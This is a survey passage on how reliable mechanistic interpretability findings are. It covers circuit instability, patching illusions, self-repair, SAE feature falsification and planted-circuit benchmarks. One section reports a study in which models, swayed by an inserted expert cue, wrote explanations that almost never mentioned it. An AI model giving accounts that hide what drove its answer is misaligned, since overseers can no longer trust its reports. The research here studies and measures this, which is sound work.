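Mahale chose these statements with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. A provider might want to include a circuit in that documentation, and an auditor would expect a second analyst with the same system and software to file something compatible. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the defensible settings lead to it, depending on how strict the regulator is. The IOI statement came from 41.1% of settings, so it fails all three thresholds. A simplified explanation for the affected person has only two possible versions, but it also fails because the more common one came from 73% of settings.

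The study has one author and covers one model and one task. A pre-registered replication on another model had not yet been run when the paper appeared. All the circuits came from one software library, whose scoring methods are fast approximations, and one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the circuits. Each setting was defensible on its own, but some of the resulting circuits may not be. The smallest got only about half of the examples right, and a competent analyst who saw that score would probably not publish them. The flip rate among publishable circuits could therefore be well below 73%.

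### The same settings, different prompts

Analysts who agree on every setting can still reach different findings if they use different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten connections each that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

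They first made 100 new prompt sets by drawing at random from the original set, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Circuits from these sets had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for fresh prompts from the same source and 0.799 for reworded prompts. Each random draw leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts, so the software works with fewer distinct examples. This helps explain why reusing old prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. The rewording figure excludes one of the three tasks, whose prompts were too simple to reword.

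Méloux and colleagues traced the problem to single connections. In GPT-2 small, they measured exactly how much each connection affected the answer on each prompt. The spread across prompts was often about half the average effect, and with the usual fast approximation it was often larger than the average. A circuit-finding program averages these scores and keeps the connections above a cutoff, so a small change in an average can add a connection to the circuit or remove it.

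Changing the settings made the circuits differ even more. One task asks the model to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On the instruction-trained Llama, six of the seven settings tested gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of the prompts, so they were about equally good by that measure. Yet one of those six circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

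This kind of instability can come from noise, which more prompts will reduce, or from several circuits fitting equally well, as A and B do in the small network, in which case no number of prompts will single one out. Statisticians call the second problem non-identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in an earlier study of small networks trained on logical functions, where they could check every possible explanation. They found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under the usual causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. For language models, Méloux and colleagues say only that the instability is consistent with non-identifiability, since noise could explain some of it.

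### Overlap depends on how researchers count it

Analysts can reach different answers even on whether two circuits are similar. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The lists from the two models had an average overlap of 0.666, which looks like good evidence that the models share a mechanism.

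But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by picking the lowest-numbered head. If all 1,024 heads in each model tied, the software would pick heads 1 to 10 both times and report perfect overlap between two models that might have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap dropped to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

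A claim about relative circuit size held up better. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit from models that had gone through different early training, and ranked the training conditions by circuit size. For each kind, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented the attention heads. This is a modest claim, since two circuits can be the same size but share no parts.

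### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Low overlap would matter much less if the circuits carried out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They ran the task in five Pythia models with five sets of words: rare, common, two levels of frequency in between, and a mixture. Three runs for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

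Connections that seemed specific to one word frequency helped almost as much with the others. Circuits for different frequencies had overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits for the same frequency, by 0.013 to 0.032, which suggested that they specialised. The researchers then took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, such as rare words, and tested the result on every frequency. Across the five models, the added connections helped other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as their own. Only 1% to 2% of the connections found in only one condition appeared in all three runs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

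A test that finds no difference may be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules that rely on different components. The same procedure detected two mechanisms there. They conclude that a circuit-finding program returns one circuit from a family of interchangeable ones. Their evidence is good for this copying task, though in the largest model, circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rare words, while circuits found with rare words scored 92.1% on common words.

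Mahale anticipated this argument and checked whether different IOI circuits got the same examples right. On average they agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given each circuit's accuracy. The studies conflict partly because they kept circuits of different quality. The copying circuits in all but the smallest model recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while many of the IOI circuits did the task badly. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because even the largest IOI circuits, which were 95% accurate, failed on different examples. Since circuits with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, the family of circuits may not be a single explanation.

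A finding can also be tested at different points in training, because the model changes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked how Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed the IOI task during training. In the smallest model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and the model's performance stayed steady.

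To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked it out for the finished model, then measured how much of the performance at earlier points in training depended on each of the algorithm's steps. Once the circuit had formed, the scores barely changed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which heads copy the right name or suppress the wrong one. The larger models gave similar results, with some differences. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, although the others did. Heads that suppress repeated names helped with the answer in Pythia but worked against it in GPT-2 small.

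So a claim about an algorithm can hold while a claim about particular heads fails. Vaguer claims are not always safer, though. "Early layers dominate" is far vaguer than a list of heads, and results under Mahale's settings repeatedly contradicted it. The steps that lasted through training describe what groups of heads do, and Tigges and colleagues confirmed each by intervening on it. Their method shows that the expected steps keep mattering, but it could miss a second route that appeared beside them, and scores of 50% to 70% are low enough to allow for one. They also studied a single family of models, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently. For now, a reader can put more trust in "heads of this type copy the name" than in "head 6 of layer 4 copies the name", unless someone has found that exact head again with other settings.

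### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to run every defensible setting and report how often the finding appears, as Mahale did. Psychologists developed this approach, called multiverse analysis, because undisclosed choices let a researcher present almost anything as significant. A regulator then doesn't have to decide which setting is correct, but the analyst still has to choose which settings to include, and including poor ones can make a sound finding look fragile. The approach also takes a lot of computing time with slower, more exact methods. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, or roughly ten hours each, so a thousand settings would take about 10,000 hours.

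Pre-registration takes less computing and prevents a different problem, in which an analyst tries several settings and reports the one she likes. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. However, the analyst must then follow the registered rules even if they turn out badly. The size rule excluded 52% of the settings. The pre-registered comparison with random circuits mixed all sizes together, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones. Only the breakdown by size showed the opposite. Pre-registration also doesn't prevent a second analyst from registering different settings.

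Some researchers try to make the circuit itself stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random, run a circuit-finding program on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component that the program selects in nearly all the runs is certified as in the circuit, and one that it nearly always rejects is certified as out. The method abstains on the rest and leaves them out. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision will stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

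r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, enough to cover one changed example. With p = 0.99 the formula gives 59, but each run uses only 1% of the examples, so the original set has to be large.

Reusing stored calculations keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run. The certified IOI circuit also needed 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one to reach the same accuracy, so abstaining seems to remove parts that were never needed. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. An analyst who ablates with zeros instead of averages may get a different circuit, which could also be certified.

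Another remedy is for analysts who check their results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance and looks once. If she checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts and stops as soon as the score looks good, she has several chances to get a good score by luck. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) replaces the single interval with a series of intervals, one for each possible stopping point, which all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over all the looks the analyst could ever take, which makes the intervals wider. After 1,000 prompts, the margin is ±0.095, against ±0.043 for the comparable interval with one look.

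A more refined version narrows the intervals when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's test on an IOI circuit with 13 heads, this version needed 102 prompts to establish that the circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875. If the analyst tests many circuits and reports the best, she needs a multiple-comparison correction, which widens the intervals.

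Asiaee says that such an interval applies to one metric and one way of intervening, and can't show that either was the right choice. One experiment compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, swapping some of their internal activity between images and checking whether the two networks still agreed. They gave the same answer in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%.

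## Does the model use the feature or component as the label says?

Analysts can reach the same finding with different prompts and settings and still be wrong about what it means. Suppose researchers find a feature in a chatbot that is active when the user seems to be a child, and claim that the chatbot uses it to choose simpler words. Four tests would each reveal a false claim of this kind in a different way.

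- **Necessity.** If the chatbot needs the feature, removing it should make replies to children harder to read. If the feature only accompanies young users, the replies will stay the same.
- **Sufficiency.** Adding the feature while an adult is writing should make the replies simpler. If the feature has no influence on word choice, nothing will happen.
- **Specificity.** Only the difficulty of the words should change, and only this feature should change it. The claim is in trouble if the replies also become ungrammatical, or if an equally strong push in an unrelated direction does the same thing.
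- **Prediction on new inputs.** The feature should be active when a ten-year-old asks about volcanoes and inactive when a parent writes about homework. If it is really a feature for words like "homework", it will get both wrong.

Prediction on new inputs shows only that the feature is present as labelled. The other three tests concern whether the model uses the feature that way, and they are harder to interpret than they look. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate an intervention that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence about a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they want tests of other routes through the model that could have produced the same effect.

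When researchers test thousands of features, some can also seem necessary by chance. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes repeated paired ablations that limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features reported as necessary, even if the researcher stops early. The method doesn't rule out real effects that have a different cause than the label suggests.

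### An intervention that works by the wrong route

One source of error is the SAE itself. To change a feature, a researcher may replace the model's activations with the SAE's approximation of them, but this also deletes everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original list of activations, D is the dictionary of feature directions, and z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. If z′ equals z, the model runs exactly as before.

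A careful edit can still give a misleading result. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three activations, in which the output is the second plus the third. The source run has activations (2, 0, 1) and output 1, and the target run has activations (0, 0, 0) and output 0. The first activation differs between the runs, but later layers do not use it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 in both runs, so the output in both comes from the third.

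Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third activation.

1. The source run's value along this direction is (2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0)/√2 = √2. The target run's value is 0.
2. The patch adds the difference, √2, times the direction to the target run. This gives √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0).
3. The output is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as in the source run.

The researcher might conclude that the model uses this direction, although the third activation is still 0. The patch read its signal from an activation that the model doesn't use and wrote it into one that is normally inactive.

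Patching the activations separately reveals the mistake, but reversing the patch does not. Setting the source run's value along the same direction to the target's produces (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the direction seems both sufficient and necessary.

| Patch into the target run | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
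| First activation only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second together | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third activation only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The row for the first and second together is the most informative, because copying both activations in full has no effect, but copying a single direction within them changes the answer.

### The patching illusion in GPT-2

The example simplifies an argument by Makelov, Lange and colleagues in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024, first released in 2023). They looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where some heads signal whether the model should avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places.

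Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in a layer of neurons and another in the running total that every layer adds its output to. A layer of neurons has about four times as many activations as the running total, so some combinations of neurons cancel out and have no later effect. These combinations correspond to the ignored first activation in the example. They removed this disconnected part from each direction and patched again. In the table, a reduction of 100% would mean that the model no longer favored the right name on average.

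| Patched activity | Reduction in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron layer, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| Running total, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the neuron layer, as in the example, the direction had a sizeable effect but the whole layer had none. The direction in the running total lost little of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. They even found an effective direction after replacing the neuron layer's weights with random numbers, so the training procedure can produce a positive result where the model has learned nothing.

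Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along trained directions changed the model's answer, but this effect also vanished when they removed the part of each direction that is disconnected from the model's output. They then proved that each such patch has an equivalent edit to the layer's weights, of the kind Meng and colleagues had used to rewrite facts. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed in layers where tracing found little, since an edit can activate a normally unused pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

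Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common, because models often have an unused neuron layer between two components that communicate through the running total. They call this argument informal. They recommend applying the patch to the running total, which no route can bypass, and checking more than the final answer.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for illusions also flags good directions. Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used, which turns an input x into activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal, so a patch along it should count as faithful. When they patch from an input of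 5 into an input of 1, the output is 5, which is correct. But after they remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8.

The output is 1.8 because Wu and colleagues patch along the remaining part of the direction without rescaling it, and that part is shorter than the original. If they rescaled it to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the output would be 5 again, but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would pass too. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, which supports the reply's general point. The test did separate the two directions in GPT-2, however.

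Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. On the IOI task, the supposedly illusory direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything, as they often see rates around 85% in their own work. Reporting the percentage reduction in the margin can also exaggerate small effects. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the margin over the other name halves but the answer stays the same. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair and tested it on that same pair, so each direction may have learned only to return one particular answer.

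The two teams agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got flip rates of about 70% in the running total and 4% in the neuron layer. Geiger is also a co-author of the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which notes that the effect seems strongest when researchers fit a direction to few examples. The objections weaken the claim that illusions are common in practice, but changing an answer by patching a direction still doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

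### Useful parts that look unnecessary

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can make a useful part seem unused. In the small network that copies its input to A and B, a researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither is necessary.

Language models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the IOI circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the right answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

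Their method looks for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

score = effect with the main parts removed − effect with the main parts present

In the small network, B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed, so its score is 1, whereas a unit that does nothing scores 0. Gong and colleagues proved that these two kinds of unit can be indistinguishable to any method that examines each part separately in the intact model.

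On GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backup heads above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the signal depends on which heads are missing and not only on the amount of damage.

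Some of the agreement was expected, since the original IOI researchers had identified the backups by a similar experiment. A score close to their procedure reached 0.971. A test that doesn't rely on those labels gives better evidence. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal output so that these heads couldn't compensate. The margin dropped by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the 0.27 figure varied widely between runs.

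The evidence beyond this circuit is thinner. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method selected to a circuit worked better than adding random heads. Only five of the eight showed an improvement over adding heads that already had a similar role. Researchers have to know the main parts before they can look for backups, so the method can't identify a component as a backup if nobody has found the part it backs up.

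A failed necessity test is therefore weak evidence against a claim, especially in larger circuits with several parts of the same kind. A passed test is also ambiguous, because later components may malfunction when they receive an activation they never normally receive.

### Testing a label with counterexamples

The tests so far cover what a feature does. Its label can also be wrong about when the feature is active, and researchers can check this by looking for inputs that contradict the label.

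*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that appeared to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the features whose activity differs most. But worked solutions also contain telltale words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". The paper shows mathematically that a sparse autoencoder can favour such a cue over reasoning itself. A single word needs only one active feature, whereas reasoning takes so many forms that describing it needs many weakly active features, which the penalty on active features tends to remove.

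One study tested the 100 strongest candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each candidate, the researchers found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became measurably more active.

That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large increase. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest response. Of the 1,400 candidates in those 14 combinations, 364 showed no clear response to inserted words.

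They examined 248 of those 364 with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini guessed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature if the guess was right, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began like a worked solution. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, to see whether the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 features passed these tests.

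The result is strong evidence against the usual way of selecting reasoning features. It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and even a useful feature may have a few exceptions. An otherwise good feature could also fail to activate on some reasoning because a more specific feature activates instead. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many features. The conference version of the paper has the broader question as its title, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*.

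Their steering experiment is less clear than the abstract's phrase "minimal changes" suggests. They strengthened three top features in Gemma 3 and tested the model on hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 33.3% with the third. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the features matter for reasoning or merely because the steering damaged the model.

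Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, responded with an SAE that reads the average activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of one token at a time. They removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether features could still detect backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought and tries another. One passage-level SAE found 66% of the cases, while two token-level SAEs found less than 5%. This suggests that some of the failure came from the type of SAE. However, it shows only that the feature can detect backtracking in text, not that the model uses the feature when it backtracks.

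Good counterexamples have to be close to the label. For a feature labelled "the word 'stop'", a random sentence about gardening is an easy test, because almost any label would correctly predict that the feature is inactive. A sentence with "stop" in an unusual phrase is much harder. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, makes this point in a blog post and draws its test sentences from features with similar directions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble ones that do. They found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and that these closer tests expose biases in existing methods.

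### Moving a state to another prompt

An intervention can work on the prompts researchers used to develop it and do much less on other prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount an experiment in which the same intervention on a sentiment circuit in Gemma 2 raised the score by 37 percentage points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. The second template started with a much higher score, so part of the difference may be that it had less room to improve.

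Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, designed a harder test for attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke tested whether the model depends on a head, whether a probe can read the task from it, whether restoring its normal activation repairs the damage from removing it, and whether its activation can carry a computation into a different prompt.

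The clock-time questions in the Qwen model show how these answers can differ. Removing five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on these questions, and at most 1.6 times less likely on other kinds. Probes on the five heads could identify which kind of question the model was answering. Restoring the leading head's activations while the model read the question reversed 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head has a role in clock arithmetic.

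Quirke then copied the head's activation from a question that required adding times into one that required subtracting them. The answer that addition would give became about 3.4 times more likely. But an activation from another subtraction question, which could not have carried an instruction to add, made the same answer about 3.8 times more likely. The head seems to have carried something general about the prompt.

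All eight heads or sets of heads that passed the other three tests failed to transfer a computation cleanly. To check that the method could work, Quirke used it to insert a known task direction into a Qwen prompt that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the head experiments. The heads might therefore have failed because the method is too weak to override a clear instruction. Quirke claims only that a component can pass some of the four tests and fail others, and ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

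Many claims also don't require transfer. A head can help with clock times by tracking the prompt's format, without containing an "add" instruction that works in other contexts. Failure to transfer is evidence against the label "this head selects addition", but not against "this head helps with questions about times".

### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

Researchers who choose a control after seeing a good result can pick one that the result will pass. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes stating in advance what result would defeat each claim. The main rule is to compare the result with a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the thing in question, and to count only the difference as evidence.

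| Claimed evidence | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Other components of the same kind and general importance do as well |
| Patching moves specific information | A patch carrying different information has the same effect |
| A direction represents the concept and drives behaviour | A direction trained on shuffled labels has the same effect |

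Eftekharizadeh applied the rule when testing whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer. A model might still use the expert's opinion internally while writing an explanation that omits it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of it in the activations.

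In the most promising case, a direction recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly. Changing the activations along it had the largest effect in the study, and this effect exceeded that of a comparable random direction in all three runs. But a direction trained the same way on shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure or the location in the model. A comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed this.

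The other rules limit the search for a method that works. Eftekharizadeh used separate sets of questions to develop a method, to settle choices such as the layer, and to run the final test, which was run only once. Failing that test couldn't justify switching to another method. A failed control means only that this experiment hasn't established that the model uses the information, which the model may still have.

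One model passed on one of the measures, but Eftekharizadeh gives two reasons to doubt that result. The real and control edits changed the activations by different amounts, and the comparison changed both which option the expert named and whether that option matched the model's answer. The study has one author and uses an artificial cue, so its figures may not apply in other settings. The shuffled-label control is easy to reuse and would suit any claim about a direction trained on labelled examples.

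### Telling similar features apart

A label can pass tests on new text and still not identify which feature affects the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active on the word "green" when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Both were active on similar texts and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

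The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one feeds. The feature that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other feeds features for writing colours as computer codes, which suggested that it would matter if the question were about a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue. The feature had looked unnecessary only because the earlier question didn't ask for a code.

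They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most, 0.446 when also given the words that each feature promotes, and 0.355 when given the later features as well.

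The usual evidence for a label was barely better than guessing at this task, although the groups were chosen to be hard. Knowing the connections helped, but not nearly enough to replace an intervention. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

| Test | Failure mode it catches | What it leaves open |
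|---|---|---|
| Remove the part | The part accompanies the behaviour but has no effect on it | A backup may hide a part that matters |
| Remove it again with the main parts gone | A backup looks irrelevant in the intact model | Researchers must already know the main parts |
| Patch or add the part | The part can't produce the behaviour | The patch may work through an idle route |
| Patch the pieces of a direction separately | An ignored signal drives an idle route | The test can also reject a good direction |
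| Compare with a direction trained on shuffled labels | The effect comes from the fitting procedure | The model may use the information elsewhere |
| Write close counterexamples | The label describes a concept, but the feature follows a cue | The model may not use the feature |
| Move the activation to a different prompt | The part carries general context and not the claimed computation | The method may be too weak to override the prompt |
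| Trace the later features it feeds | Two features share a label but do different jobs | Only an intervention can confirm the difference |

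## How do the methods score when the right answer is known?

Researchers who run these tests on an ordinary language model rarely find out whether the result was right, because nobody has an independent record of what the model does inside. They can avoid this problem by planting a mechanism of their own choosing in a network and checking whether a method finds it. They can then measure the method's hit rate (how often it reports something that is there) and its false-alarm rate (how often it reports something that isn't).

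Published papers rarely list the mechanisms that a method missed. They also don't supply a known right answer, because a later paper that revises a claim may itself be wrong. A null control such as a random network can measure false alarms, but it contains no mechanism for the method to find or miss.

### Networks that contain a known algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so researchers know exactly which parts do what. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled networks are unusual, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they use no superposition. A method that succeeds on a compiled network may therefore not work on one that learned from data.

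Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more natural-looking networks to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component, swapped that component's activation between two inputs, and penalised the network when its output didn't match the algorithm's output under the same swap. But a network trained this way to compute 3x + 2 can get every answer right and pass every swap while components outside the circuit also affect the output. So they also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI task.

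On 16 of these networks, ACDC, a circuit-finding method that tests connections by patching them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to decide which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits researchers had found by hand, showed no significant difference between the two.

A fast gradient-based method did poorly, possibly because of how the circuits were planted. The gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. They call the collection a worst-case test and expect a method that fails on it to fail on large models too. But a method that failed because of a peculiarity of the planted networks could still work on large models. Components outside the planted circuits also affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero, so the circuits are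 not perfectly isolated.

### A shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) so that researchers could compare methods on the same models, prompts and measures. It has public leaderboards and a private test set. A community competition took its tasks from the benchmark (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It measures a circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and reports the average distance from a perfect match, so a researcher can't improve the score by picking a convenient size. Faithfulness is a substitute for the right answer in GPT-2 and Llama, because nobody planted the circuits in those models. The benchmark can check connections against a known circuit only in the IOI network from InterpBench.

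| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI (0 is best) | Ranking of connections in the planted IOI network (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fast approximation from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of activations, with no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |

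Patching every connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because this method is slow. The method with no intervention scored poorly in GPT-2 but respectably on the planted circuit. Either faithfulness is a poor guide to whether a method recovers the right circuit, or the planted network is unusual, and the table doesn't show which.

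The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. If the researcher replaces the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32. The best method across tasks was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for the variable. SAE features did no better than single neurons. For the carry, though, every method was at chance on Gemma and had only slight success on Llama. The methods may have failed, or these models may add without a carry variable. Researchers could tell which by testing the methods on a model with a planted carry.

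### When the score prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the more faithful of two given circuits is also the better one. Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits. They made rival circuits of equal size by replacing some of the known circuit's parts. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then counted how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score agrees with the model less often on those prompts.

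When Geng and colleagues replaced the rest of the network with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. The rates were higher, at 13.2% to 24.4%, for circuits that four automated methods had found in the language models. Replacing activations with zeros gave much worse results on some tasks. On one InterpBench task, the score then misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one, and the circuit it preferred agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average. A search program that optimises this score well can therefore still discard the right mechanism.

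Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which give the circuit's own parts inputs they would not normally get. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 of them, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, on new prompts as well. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair and included only misranked pairs, so the result doesn't show how often restoring signals would reverse a correct ranking.

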